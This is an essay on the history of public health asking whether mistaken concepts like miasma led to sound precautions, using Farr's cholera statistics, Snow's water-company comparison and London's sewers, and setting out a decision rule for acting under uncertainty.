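# When prescientific concepts have supported correct precautions

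## What it means for a vague concept to support a correct precaution

After the "Great Stink" of 1858, when a hot summer made the smell of the Thames unbearable, London built a system of main sewers to rid itself of foul air. Halliday (2001) recounts in *Death and miasma in Victorian London* that most of the medical profession believed foul air caused diseases, including cholera. Foul air does not cause cholera, but the sewers also carried off the sewage that was causing it by contaminating the drinking water.

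So people with a false account of a disease built something that protected them from it. More generally, how far should people rely on a vague or mistaken understanding of a danger when they decide what to do? The question is current because people now use terms such as "general intelligence" and "superintelligence" to argue for precautions against AI systems, and nobody has a tested theory behind those terms either.

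### Concepts, signs and mechanisms

A prescientific concept is a category people use to describe or predict something before there is a tested theory of what causes it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wrote in 1950 of the "inexact, prescientific concept", in a passage that De Benedetto (2023) quotes, meaning the rough notion a scientist or philosopher starts from and replaces with an exact one. "Warm" gives way to "warmer than", and that in turn to a temperature in degrees. Carnap did not think roughness a fault in itself. On his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a concept needs replacing only when it is too inexact for the purpose at hand, and otherwise people can leave it alone. (Nobody needs a thermometer to decide whether to take a coat.)

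Carnap worried about inexactness, but many historical concepts were also mistaken, which does a different kind of damage. "Warm" is merely vague, but "foul air", as an explanation of cholera, was also wrong about how people fell ill.

A precaution is an action taken to prevent a harm whose cause or probability is not yet established. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of a failure to take precautions. Regulators disregarded the danger because there was no proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Governments formally endorsed the opposite policy in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

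A sign is an observable feature, such as a smell, that people take as evidence of a danger they cannot observe. A mechanism is the process by which the danger actually causes harm. People can have a fairly good sign and a badly wrong account of the mechanism, as was roughly the case in London.

### Miasma, contagion and germs

People thought miasma was harmful air that rose from rotting matter and caused disease. The historian Melanie Kiechle, in Nursing Clio's *Miasma Theory* (2025), traces the idea to the Hippocratic treatise *Airs, Waters, and Places*. On this view, illness came from a place, not from a sick person. The stench of decay was a sign of miasma, but a miasma could also be odourless. The reformer Edwin Chadwick treated the smell itself as the cause of disease, with the phrase "all smell is disease".

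Anyone could apply the idea that filth causes disease, but the results were mixed. In 1793, the physician Benjamin Rush blamed Philadelphia's yellow fever epidemic on a heap of rotting coffee beans. He was wrong, because mosquitoes carry yellow fever. During the 1854 cholera outbreak in Providence, Rhode Island, the physician Edwin Snow connected the two worst concentrations of deaths to a polluted canal and a cluster of filthy hog pens. The canal was a more plausible source, since polluted water can spread cholera.

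The zymotic theory, which dominated British thinking about disease from the 1840s to the 1870s, treated illness as a chemical process resembling fermentation, which decaying matter set off in the blood. The theory was false, but *Against Selective Realism(s)* (Tulodziecki 2016) shows that a surprising number of its predictions were correct. One was that the air would be dirtier where more people died. The chemist Robert Angus Smith tested this by shaking samples of air with distilled water and measuring the organic matter left in the water, and he found the most in the Manchester districts with the highest death rates. The statistician William Farr worked out a law relating mortality to population density, and its figures closely matched the deaths recorded in London's 30 statistical districts. Farr and Smith were right that death rates rose with crowding and filth, though they were wrong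 about why.

The rival idea was contagion, the passing of disease from person to person or through goods. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, credit its first clear statement to the Italian physician Girolamo Fracastoro, who in 1546 proposed that "seeds" of disease travelled directly, indirectly or at a distance. Contagionists and miasmatists then argued for centuries. Quarantine sometimes failed, which suggested bad air, but bad air did not always make people ill at a distance, which suggested contagion. Contingent contagionists took a middle position, that a disease might pass between people in impure air but not in clean air. Practising doctors often drew on both ideas. *When filth became dangerous* (2025), a study of Swedish provincial doctors in the early nineteenth century, describes how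 they used miasma and contagion to decide when and where to clean.

According to germ theory, specific microorganisms cause specific infectious diseases. The theory was established mainly between the 1860s and 1880s, and Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch did much of the decisive work. With it, investigators could look for one microbe behind each disease and for the way it spread, such as through water in the case of cholera.

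Historians of medicine disagree about how useful the concept of miasma was. Kiechle thinks it gave useful guidance, such as avoiding swamps, removing filth, building sewers and ventilating rooms. *How did we get here* (2021), a review of research on respiratory infection, argues almost the opposite, that talk of "bad" air identified no causative agent and offered little basis for controlling infection. Kiechle seems to be right about waste removal, since cities were clearing filth to prevent miasma well before Koch. The review's case is stronger for precautions that have nothing to do with air. In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that handwashing greatly reduced deaths from childbed fever in a maternity clinic, but doctors who blamed miasma and unbalanced humours could see no reason for it.

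### Three senses of "correct"

Someone who calls a precaution correct may mean that the danger was real, that the action reduced it, or that the action was reasonable on the evidence of the time. An action can pass one of these tests and fail another. Yellow fever was a real danger in Philadelphia, but removing the rotting coffee blamed for it would not have reduced the danger, because mosquitoes spread the disease. Semmelweis's colleagues also faced a real danger, but they rejected handwashing, which would have reduced it.

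Whether an action was reasonable is a separate question from whether it turned out well. The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* illustrates this with a person who takes candy from a baby for fun, not knowing that the candy is poisoned. This saves the baby's life, but the person deserves no credit. A kinder person would have left the candy, and the baby would have died. The philosopher Derek Parfit handled such cases by distinguishing what is wrong given all the facts, what is wrong given the agent's beliefs, and what is wrong given the available evidence. Philosophers dispute whether these are different senses of "wrong", but the verdicts can differ either way. The difference between belief and evidence matters a good deal for precautions, because a sincere belief in miasma does not make an action reasonable if the available evidence supported a different explanation.

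An action can be reasonable even when the agent knows it is not the best one. Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness* discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor must choose among three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will bring some relief. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe drug A, despite knowing that one of the other two would work better. Many precautions are like this, because the people who took them lacked full knowledge and would otherwise have done something cheaper or more precise.

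These distinctions are easy to miss in hindsight. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), undergraduates read about medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their outcomes, and rated the quality of the thinking behind the decisions. They gave higher ratings to decisions that ended well, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of one of these experiments, found the same effect among 692 participants. The same bias could affect anyone who admires the Victorian sewers.

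### A rule for deciding

Whether a precaution is reasonable depends on its cost and the loss it is expected to prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this principle, which weather forecasters use, to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work running up the hill, the alarm costs about $60. If a wolf would take three sheep, the loss is about $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%.

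That calculation assumes the villagers always save the sheep. Most precautions do less, so the rule needs a term for how well the action works:

Act when p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability of the harm, L is its size, e is the share of it that the action removes, and C is the cost of acting, in the same units as L. Doctors have an equivalent rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states that a patient should have a treatment when the probability of disease exceeds the harm of the treatment divided by the product of the treatment's relative risk reduction and the harm of the disease. Multiplying both sides by that product gives the same inequality.

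Suppose there is a 10% chance of an epidemic that would kill 10,000 people, and a measure that would halve the deaths. The measure prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 500 expected deaths, so it is easily worth taking even if it does harm equivalent to 100 deaths. If the chance of an epidemic is only 3%, the measure prevents 150 expected deaths and is still worth taking. The table gives the expected deaths prevented for some other values.

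| Share of the harm removed (e) | p = 3% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 100 | 500 |
| −0.2 | −60 | −200 | −1,000 |

When e is 0.5, the measure breaks even at a p of 2%, so a vague concept can be good enough. People who suspect that something about a place makes its residents ill may not know whether the chance of an epidemic is 5% or 40%, but they don't need to find out before acting if the precaution is cheap and works.

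They will often act for nothing. Roulston and Smith point out that a boy who sensibly warns when the chance of danger is 10% could be wrong as much as 90% of the time. A run of false alarms is thus poor evidence that the boy was foolish, but it does make villagers stop coming. When Roulston and Smith assume that people heed warnings less as false alarms increase, the best threshold for a warning rises to about 58% in their simplest model, even where C is close to zero. They note that the UK Met Office was using 60% for early warnings of severe weather. C should therefore include any loss of the trust that people will need for the next alarm.

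The bottom row of the table shows an action that makes matters worse by a fifth (e = −0.2). It adds 200 expected deaths when the chance of an epidemic is 10%, and 1,000 when the chance is 50%, so the expected harm grows as the danger becomes more certain. London's earlier sewers are an example of a harmful action. As Jimenez and colleagues note, the sewers emptied raw sewage into the river that supplied much of the city's drinking water, and so helped to spread cholera.

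In general, vagueness about the danger affects p, and error about the mechanism affects e. Vagueness is often tolerable because p may only need to exceed a low threshold. An error about e can change the sign of the whole product, and more evidence that the danger is real won't correct it.

One objection is that nobody facing a poorly understood danger can supply these numbers. Decision rules that do without probabilities don't remove this difficulty, because they can conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The death of the lake counts as a loss of 12, and the chemical's side effects on animals as a loss of 5. A rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome favours doing nothing, because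 the worst case is a dead lake plus poisoned water, a loss of 17. A rule of minimising the largest possible regret favours adding the chemical, because the regret of having let a curable lake die (7) exceeds the regret of a useless treatment (5). Some idea of whether the remedy works would help most. By the expected-value rule, adding the chemical is right if the chance that it would make the difference is above 5/12, or about 42%, so people need only judge whether the chance is above or below that figure, without estimating it exactly.

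People can also improve their estimates by acting. The economist Alan Randall argues that a remedy should both protect against the threat and produce evidence about the threat and the remedy. He also argues that people should accept weaker initial evidence for remedies likely to do both. Such evidence is feedback, meaning evidence people get after taking a precaution about whether it worked.

### Four questions for each case

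To judge a historical precaution, one has to ask what the concept referred to, what people did because of it, what happened, and whether they could have known better at the time.

In the first century BCE, the Roman scholar Marcus Terentius Varro wrote that swamps bred minute creatures that floated in the air and entered the body through the mouth and nose. This concept correctly identified swamps as dangerous, but for the wrong reason. Such ideas led the Romans to adopt a policy of draining swamps, which reduced malaria by removing the breeding grounds of mosquitoes. Jimenez and colleagues call this a mistaken theory giving good results. The Romans could have noticed that fewer people fell ill near a drained swamp, but that observation would have supported the precaution without correcting the theory, because drainage removes both the bad air and the mosquitoes.

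Contemporaries had more evidence about cholera. *Epidemic Cholera*, a nineteenth-century review of theories of the disease, granted that it was worst in hot, humid places and in dirty, unventilated cities, as miasma theory would predict. But cholera had also broken out in dry places and at great elevations, and had sometimes lasted through the winter, while many parts of the world with plenty of heat, moisture and rotting matter had never had it. The review rejected the miasmatic hypothesis, "although so plausibly supported".

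## Foul air and the sewers of London

The officials who rebuilt London's drains in the mid-nineteenth century had fairly good reasons to believe in miasma. By 1850 a famous chemist had explained how decay might cause disease, and the country's death statistics seemed to support his explanation.

### The case for foul air

The chemist, Justus von Liebig, based part of his argument on brewing. When brewers add yeast to wort, the sugary liquid from which they make beer, the yeast multiplies while the sugar turns into alcohol and carbonic acid. Liebig thought yeast was decomposing gluten, which made the gluten around it decompose too. William Farr, who ran statistics at the General Register Office, which recorded deaths in England and Wales, thought epidemic diseases worked in a similar way. In *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation* (1852), his General Register Office report on the cholera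 of 1848–49, he proposed that each such disease had its own organic matter, which turned some substance in the blood into more of itself. He called the matter behind cholera "cholerine".

This version of the zymotic theory could explain why people rarely caught smallpox twice, since the first attack would have used up a substance in the blood. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, adds that heat speeds up decay, which would explain why cholera was worst in hot weather. Farr was less dogmatic than the word "miasma" suggests. According to Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, Farr believed that most epidemic poisons entered the body through the lungs. But his report left open whether the poison of cholera travelled in air or in water.

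Halliday notes that Edwin Chadwick, in his 1842 report on the sanitary condition of the labouring population, argued for better house drainage to remove noxious smells from dwellings. Chadwick wanted each city to build a single system of pipes and sewers that would bring in large amounts of water and carry it out with the waste. Gallardo-Albarrán (2024), in *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective*, credits him with giving local governments a way to work out what they needed to build, and with moving attention from sick individuals to their surroundings. The plan didn't depend on Liebig's chemistry, because anyone who believed that filth somehow made people ill would have wanted much the same pipes.

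### Farr's law of elevation

By Farr's count, cholera killed 53,293 people in England and Wales in 1849. Registrars in 85 of the 623 districts recorded no cholera deaths, and most of those districts lay high up, near the sources of rivers. The disease was three times as deadly on the coast as inland. In London, which Farr divided into 38 districts, about 100 in every 10,000 people died in the 19 lowest districts and 33 in the 19 highest. Elevation matched the pattern of deaths much better than wealth or crowding did.

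He summed up the relation in a formula, given here with h for height:

C = C′ × (h′ + a) / (h + a)

C and C′ are the cholera deaths per 10,000 people in two places, h and h′ are the heights of those places in feet above the high-water mark of the Thames, and a is a constant, 12.8. If 174 people in 10,000 die at river level, the formula gives 174 × 12.8 / (90 + 12.8), or about 22, at a height of 90 feet. Farr pointed out that people live in rooms above the ground. If they spend their time 13 feet up on average, the constant accounts for that extra height, and mortality is inversely proportional to the height at which people live under the formula.

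| Height above high water (feet) | Deaths per 10,000 by the formula | Deaths per 10,000 observed, 1849 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

Farr derived the constant from the deaths of 1849, so the next epidemic was a better test of his formula than those deaths were. Early in 1854, *Mortality from Cholera Influenced by Elevation*, a note in a medical journal, reported 31 deaths per 100,000 people from the new epidemic in districts below 20 feet, and 16, 11, 4 and 3 in the next four bands of 20 feet each. Farr's formula, starting from the 31 and applied at the middle of each band, gives 17, 11, 9 and 7. These figures are close for the second and third bands and too high for the top two, though few people had yet died. Marylebone, at 100 feet, was an exception, with 13 deaths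 per 100,000 where the formula gives about 6.

Farr's law relating cholera deaths to elevation was another accurate prediction from a false theory. *Results of the Cholera in 1854*, published in March 1855, used the 1849 figures to calculate what an insurer could have charged. A £1,000 policy would have cost £12 for someone living below 20 feet and £2 for someone living above 100 feet. William Duncan, the medical officer of health for Liverpool, grouped his city's districts by elevation and found that they followed the law too. In 1961, the American epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir plotted Farr's results and thought they would be "impressive to any scientist at any time" (quoted by Tulodziecki).

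### Why the law fitted

Farr thought height mattered because organic matter collected at the bottom of the London basin and rotted there. He asked an astronomer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich to estimate how much water evaporated from the Thames, and concluded that about four million gallons rose into the city's air on a summer's day. On summer nights the river was also warmer than the air above it, at 64°F against 52°F, so he expected it to keep giving off tainted vapour while people slept. He expected the vapour to thin out as it rose, so that fewer people would die on higher ground.

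The true explanation is that sewage flows downhill, so people on lower ground generally drank more of it. Farr himself described how the sewage of each terrace of houses ran through the terrace below, and how the lowest ground hardly drained at all, so filth soaked into the soil and the wells. The water companies made the difference larger. Many of the low districts south of the river bought water pumped from the Thames in the middle of London, where the sewers emptied, while some of the higher districts to the north-west bought water from further upstream.

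Farr had figures that pointed to this. In the six districts with water from Kew and Hammersmith, upstream of the city, 15 people in 10,000 died of cholera in 1849. The rate was 48 in the 20 districts that used smaller rivers, and 123 in the 12 that used the Thames between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge. He even recorded that Westminster, the only one of London's nine lowest districts to take its water from the Chelsea Company, had 68 deaths per 10,000, while the other eight had between 97 and 205.

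Eyler shows why this did not change Farr's mind in 1852. Farr accepted that the river was filthy, but he regarded filthy water as one more source of miasma. That made the theory hard to refute, because any harm from bad water could be attributed to the air above it. In December 1853 Farr wrote that dirty water and dirty air both "sink towards the bottom of the London basin". Because both collected in the same low-lying districts, comparing one district with another could not show which was killing people. That required comparing people who lived in the same place but drank different water.

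Exceptions to the law did little to weaken the foul-air theory either. Merthyr Tydfil, a Welsh mining town in the hills, lost more of its people to cholera than Cardiff, the port below it. Farr blamed the state of the streets, where people threw their slops into open gutters and the stench in dry weather was almost unbearable. He also mentioned that household refuse probably seeped through the ground into the town's wells. Here again filth was a good clue to where cholera would strike, and people could still blame the foul air.

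### Snow and the two water companies

John Snow, a London doctor best known for his work on anaesthesia, reasoned from the symptoms of cholera. Most epidemic diseases start with a fever, which suggested a poison in the blood, but cholera starts in the gut. Snow inferred that people swallowed the poison, that it multiplied in their intestines and that it left the body in their diarrhoea. Others then swallowed it from dirty hands and food in the crowded rooms of the poor, or from drinking water that contained sewage.

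Snow's account fitted some facts that were awkward for the miasma theory. Miners suffered badly from cholera, though Tulodziecki notes that mines should have been fairly safe according to the miasma theory, because nothing was rotting in them. Snow explained that miners spent eight or nine hours underground without privies and ate there with unwashed hands. Doctors who visited the sick but ate nothing in the room usually escaped the disease, while friends who came for a visit or a funeral often caught it.

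He also found towns that had changed their water supply. Exeter drew on streams full of sewage in 1832, when cholera killed 347 people there. It then moved its supply two miles upriver, and in 1849 cholera killed 44. Hull had a small supply of clean spring water in 1832, when about 300 people died. By 1849 it had a plentiful supply from a tidal river that received half the town's sewage, and 1,178 people died. Farr repeated both cases in his report and called Snow's theory the most important yet proposed.

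A change in London's water supply then provided the comparison that Farr's figures lacked. Two companies, the Southwark and Vauxhall and the Lambeth, had competed for customers in the same streets of South London, so neighbouring houses often had different suppliers. In 1849 both companies took their water from the Thames in central London. By 1854 the Lambeth had moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of the tide and the city's sewage, but the Southwark and Vauxhall had not moved its own. This created a natural experiment, in which circumstances sort people into groups much as an experimenter would. About 300,000 people, rich and poor, drank water from one company or the other, and they had not chosen their supplier for health reasons.

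When cholera returned in 1854, Snow went to the houses where people had died and asked who supplied the water. If nobody knew, he tested it for salt, because the tide carried seawater up to Battersea but not to Thames Ditton. Farr arranged for local registrars to continue the inquiry after Snow's seven weeks. Snow set out the results for the whole epidemic in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856).

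| Period in 1854 | Deaths, Southwark and Vauxhall (266,516 people) | Deaths, Lambeth (173,748 people) | Ratio of death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 weeks | 286 | 14 | 13 to 1 |
| Next 3 weeks | 977 | 84 | 8 to 1 |
| Last 10 weeks | 2,443 | 313 | 5 to 1 |

After dividing the deaths with no known water supplier between the companies, Snow estimated 160 deaths per 10,000 among Southwark and Vauxhall customers and 27 per 10,000 among Lambeth customers. If Southwark and Vauxhall customers had died at the Lambeth rate, about 3,500 fewer people would have died in South London that year. The ratio between the two groups' death rates also fell over time, roughly as one would expect from Snow's theory, since people who caught cholera from water would go on to infect others who drank clean water.

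Competent people still doubted him, and some of their reasons were good. The physician Edmund Parkes, who reviewed Snow's book in 1855, saw that Snow did not yet know how many households each company supplied in the streets they shared. Snow had therefore compared all of one company's customers with all of the other's. Many of the Southwark and Vauxhall's customers lived in areas that it alone supplied, and those areas differed in elevation, income and housing, so the book did not really contain the famous natural experiment. The salt test was also weaker than Snow first supposed. He seems to have based it on a single sample from each company, and realised only later that the saltiness of the Southwark and Vauxhall's water varied by a factor of 20.

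Parkes was no more impressed by Snow's work in Soho. More than 500 people near the Broad Street pump had fallen ill within a few days in 1854, and Snow showed that most of the dead had probably drunk from it. Parkes replied that London had so many wells that any outbreak would have one near its centre. There was also direct evidence against Snow. In 1832 men had tasted and even drunk the evacuations of cholera patients without harm, and washerwomen who handled the linen of the sick did not seem to fall ill more often than others. Snow would not accept that any other cause played a part, and to most doctors this looked like a refusal to consider what they already knew.

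Snow answered the main objection in 1856, once he could calculate death rates for the districts that both companies supplied. In the 21 sub-districts the Lambeth Company supplied, the death rate over the first seven weeks was 47 per 10,000 for the Southwark and Vauxhall's customers and 7 for the Lambeth's. An official inquiry matched lists of deaths to lists of customers and found a smaller gap over the whole epidemic, 125 against 37. Snow pointed out that poor tenants often gave the wrong house number. Since most deaths were in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, most mistakes would move a death from that company to the other and make the two look more alike than they were. He was right, and even the official figures showed a difference of more than three to one.

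The Soho outbreak also gave him an argument against the view that filth in general caused cholera. A cesspool had been leaking into the Broad Street well for months, and hundreds of people had drunk the water every day with few ill effects. The outbreak began only after someone who used the privy above the cesspool fell ill with cholera. Evidently, filthy water caused the disease only when it contained something from a patient.

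None of this proved how the water caused harm, so doctors could accept Snow's figures without his theory. A committee of the General Board of Health granted that water containing sewage had contributed to the epidemic, but held that the poison could form in either foul air or foul water. In the 1850s, Farr similarly reasoned that water gave off vapour from every cistern and tap, so people might inhale the harmful matter that Snow thought they drank.

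That doubt about the theory was reasonable, but Farr rightly did not treat it as a reason to leave the water alone. In 1852 he thought that sewage reached people's drinking water only in some places or in rare circumstances, but he still wrote that "the risk is too tremendous to be incurred" by a city that could obtain clean water. He was applying the previous section's rule for precautions to a danger he thought fairly improbable. Parliament passed an Act that year to move the companies' intakes out of the tidal Thames, two years before Snow began his door-to-door inquiries in South London.

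### Cesspools, sewers and the river

While Farr and Snow were still collecting figures, other officials were acting on the miasma theory, and at first they made the water worse. Londoners had traditionally kept their sewage in cesspits, which men emptied from time to time. Before 1815 householders could not lawfully connect their drains to the sewers, which were for rainwater. *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities, 1831–1866* (Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor, 2018) reports that after the authorities lifted the ban, affluent families installed flush toilets, which emptied through the sewers into the rivers. Water companies were piping water from the same rivers into more than 150,000 households by 1828.

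Chadwick criticised London's eight separate commissions of sewers as ineffective and badly coordinated. In 1848 a single Metropolitan Commission of Sewers, with Chadwick as a leading member, replaced nearly all of them. It set out to abolish cesspools, connect houses to the sewers and flush the accumulated filth into the Thames. In March 1849 two of its engineers, Austin and Smith, wrote in *Descriptive Report on the State of the Sewers* that they had found foul deposits and a disgusting smell even beneath the expensive squares near Hyde Park. They warned that some sewers were so decayed that flushing might make them collapse.

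Chadwick knew that this would pollute the river, but he judged the harm to be "of almost inappreciable magnitude" compared with the illness caused by keeping filth in crowded districts. If disease came from bad air, he was probably right, because sewage in a wide river gives off less into the air people breathe than sewage under the kitchen floor. But hundreds of thousands of people drank water from the river, and that water could carry disease.

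Cholera reached London in the autumn of 1848 and killed 2,026 people in the worst week of September 1849. More than 14,000 Londoners died over the whole epidemic. Nobody can say how many would have lived if the commission had left the cesspools alone, since sewage had been running into the Thames for decades and cholera had also struck in 1832, before the flushing began. In Farr's figures for 1849, the death rate was eight times as high among people who drank from the river in central London as among those who drank from it upstream. Flushing sent more sewage into the central stretch during the epidemic. Davenport and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened elsewhere, and that towns which kept their cesspits and scattered wells could have been at lower risk of a major outbreak than towns that modernised early.

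By the summer of 1858, the filth that Chadwick had removed from houses was stinking in the Thames beside Parliament. Roberts's *On the Influences of Non-Specific Emanations on the Public Health* (1871) retells an account of this Great Stink by the Bristol physician William Budd, who thought smells in themselves were harmless. In Budd's account, people of all classes predicted cholera and fever, but London's health remained remarkably good, with less fever, diarrhoea and dysentery than the year before.

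One summer is not a controlled test, but Londoners' good health during the worst smell they had ever known counted against Chadwick's belief that all smell is disease. The smell probably no longer went with the danger, because most people had stopped drinking water from the foul stretch of the Thames. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company had been moving its intake up to Hampton, according to *Progress of Sanitary Legislation*, and after 1857 the law required every London company that used river water to take it from above the tide and filter it. *The Thames*, an article of July 1858, dismissed much of the alarm as exaggeration and said the real risk was to people near the river who still took their water from it.

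Parliament nevertheless acted on the smell, and that summer it finally allowed the engineer Joseph Bazalgette to go ahead with his plan for draining London. His main sewers ran roughly parallel to the Thames. They caught the contents of the older sewers before these could reach the river in central London, and carried them to outfalls well east of the city. The sewage entered the river there untreated, but downstream and away from where people lived and where the water companies drew their supply.

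Chadwick's flushing and Bazalgette's sewers both followed from the belief that people should not have to breathe the products of decay. In 1848 the smell was in the houses, so officials moved the filth to the river, and when the river smelled in 1858, they moved the filth out of London. Only the second move took sewage away from drinking water, and the concept of miasma gave the people involved no reason to look for that difference. The danger was equally real in both cases, but e, the earlier rule's term for the share of the harm that an action removes, was negative for the flushing and positive for the new sewers.

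### The last epidemic

Cholera came back in 1866, when Bazalgette's system covered most of London but not yet the East End. A *Report of the Medical Officer of Health* for the City of London compared the death rates in five parts of the city over three epidemics.

| Part of London | Average height (feet) | 1849 | 1854 | 1866 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 8 | 120 | 87 | 8 | 72 |
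| East | 30 | 66 | 29 | 64 | 53 |
| West | 32 | 34 | 51 | 4 | 29 |
| Central | 50 | 44 | 16 | 9 | 23 |
| North | 89 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 14 |

*Deaths from cholera per 10,000 people, to the nearest whole number.*

The south of London was as low-lying as ever, but its cholera death rate fell by nine-tenths between 1854 and 1866. The rate more than doubled in the East End, which is 22 feet higher. This should have ended belief in the law of elevation. But the medical officer pointed to the averages in the last column, which still rise steadily as the ground falls because the two earlier epidemics outweigh the third.

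The immediate cause of the deaths in the East End was contaminated water from a private company. The new sewers therefore do not deserve all the credit for the contrast, even though the one area they did not protect was the one that suffered. Farr noticed early in the epidemic that the deaths were concentrated among customers of the East London Waterworks Company, and he pressed for an investigation. Inspectors found that the company had been illegally pumping water from a reservoir at Old Ford that it claimed it had stopped using. Sewage from the new sewers of West Ham had got into the reservoir, so once again a sanitary improvement in one place had poisoned the water in another. Deaths fell suddenly once the company changed its supply.

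South London had gained both new sewers and cleaner water since 1854, and the 1866 figures alone don't show how much each helped. The water probably helped more, because Snow had already found that changing the water supply alone cut the death rate by about five-sixths.

The outbreak persuaded Farr that cholera spread mainly through water. He still thought it might also spread through personal contact, air and sewer vapour, but he attributed no more than 5 deaths per 10,000 in London to these together, and the rest to water. His ideas about disease had also moved from Liebig's chemistry towards Pasteur's work on fermentation, which helped to persuade him. He never gave up the law of elevation, which Snow, who died in 1858, had called a remarkable coincidence, and he included a modified version of it in his report on 1866.

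### What the works achieved

Cholera epidemics were rare, so the effect of sewers and piped water on deaths in ordinary years matters more. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2023), in *New Perspectives on the Contribution of Sanitary Investments to Mortality Decline*, studied English towns from 1845 to 1909. They calculated each urban district's accumulated investment in sewers and in water supply and compared it with deaths in the district. After 1880, growth in a district's sewer investment was associated with a fall in deaths from all causes, and the size of the fall depended on how much the district had also invested in water. Investment in water was associated with lower infant and child mortality between 1845 and 1884, but the association was much smaller and less certain in later decades.

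These are associations, and towns that spent heavily on drains may have improved in other ways too. Still, the pattern makes sense if, as Aidt and colleagues suggest, sewers and water supplies block different routes of infection. Sewers remove excrement from yards, where flies and children can reach it, and a clean water supply keeps it out of what people drink.

Gallardo-Albarrán's survey of studies from many countries finds that infant mortality fell by roughly 10 to 30% after cities provided clean water and sanitation. That range can't be used to judge the miasma theory, because it combines projects with quite different origins. Reformers built the early sewers and waterworks to get rid of filth and foul air. Filtration spread widely only near the end of the nineteenth century, when germs had become the focus of public health, and chlorination came later. London's water companies, however,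 had to filter river water from 1857, long before anyone understood why filtering worked. People argued about whether it helped until the 1870s, when bacteriologists found that sand filters purify water by a biological process.

The best-known estimates for the later measures come from the United States. *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (Cutler and Miller, 2005) compared cities that adopted filtration and chlorination at different times in the early twentieth century. It credited clean water with nearly half of the fall in total mortality in major cities and three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality. *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022) repeated the analysis with more cities and a wider range of measures. It credited filtration with an 11 to 12% fall in infant mortality,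 and concluded that none of the measures studied, including chlorination and sewage treatment, had contributed substantially to the overall decline.

The lower estimate fits better with what is known about how these diseases spread. Davenport and colleagues cite a survey of historical outbreaks in which contaminated water caused 83% of classic cholera outbreaks and 74% of typhoid outbreaks, but fewer than 2% of ordinary salmonella outbreaks. Clean water should therefore greatly reduce cholera and typhoid but do little to prevent many of the infections that give babies diarrhoea. As expected, typhoid deaths in Philadelphia fell quickly after the city began to filter its water, while deaths from diarrhoea hardly changed. In England and Wales, too, cholera disappeared after 1866 and typhoid was in decline by the 1870s, but deaths from diarrhoea did not fall decisively until after 1900. Davenport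 and colleagues think English infants rarely drank untreated water in the first place.

The works that reformers built against foul air seem to have saved lives, but they were safest where something also kept sewage out of the water supply. Some governments worried about this at the time, and Prussia prohibited towns from pouring untreated sewage into rivers. The same precaution would have prevented much harm in London.

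Hamburg began building modern sewers in 1842 and waterworks in 1849, earlier than most large cities in Europe, but it supplied unfiltered water from the Elbe. The adjoining city of Altona took its water from the same river, downstream of Hamburg's sewage, but filtered it. When cholera arrived in 1892, it killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg, while Altona largely escaped. People in the two cities breathed much the same air, so foul air is unlikely to explain the difference.

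## Bad air after germ theory

Evidence like that from Hamburg and Altona discredited the miasma explanation for one disease after another, including childbed fever, malaria and yellow fever. By the 1930s most public health officials had gone further and concluded that hardly any disease spread through the air. They were wrong, since tuberculosis, measles, chickenpox and COVID-19 all spread that way.

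### Chapin's case against infected air

Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, did more than anyone to bring about this change. Chapin (1910) recalled in *The Sources and Modes of Infection* that when he started work in 1884, officials still thought germs commonly grew in decaying matter. The discovery of bacteria had at first strengthened the old belief that filth caused disease, because almost everything that rotted contained bacteria. Officials also thought that contagious diseases spread mainly through the air.

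Chapin thought the belief in airborne disease rested on a bad analogy. Malaria and yellow fever had seemed the clearest examples, and people had assumed on much weaker evidence that other diseases spread the same way. Once researchers showed that mosquitoes carried both, the analogy gave no reason to think other diseases were airborne.

Chapin also examined the best evidence that smallpox spread through the air, which people believed it could do over longer distances than any other disease. In 1881 an English investigator named Power had found that cases around the Fulham smallpox hospital in London became steadily less common with distance, for at least a mile in every direction. Chapin replied that later reports of this kind proved unsound when examined. In Gateshead, the medical officer traced 52 of the 56 cases within half a mile of the hospital to contact with other patients. Providence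 kept its own smallpox patients, about a dozen at most, within 500 feet of some cottages and a busy excursion ground, and nobody there caught the disease. Chapin saw no reason why ten patients at 500 feet should be less dangerous than a hundred at a mile.

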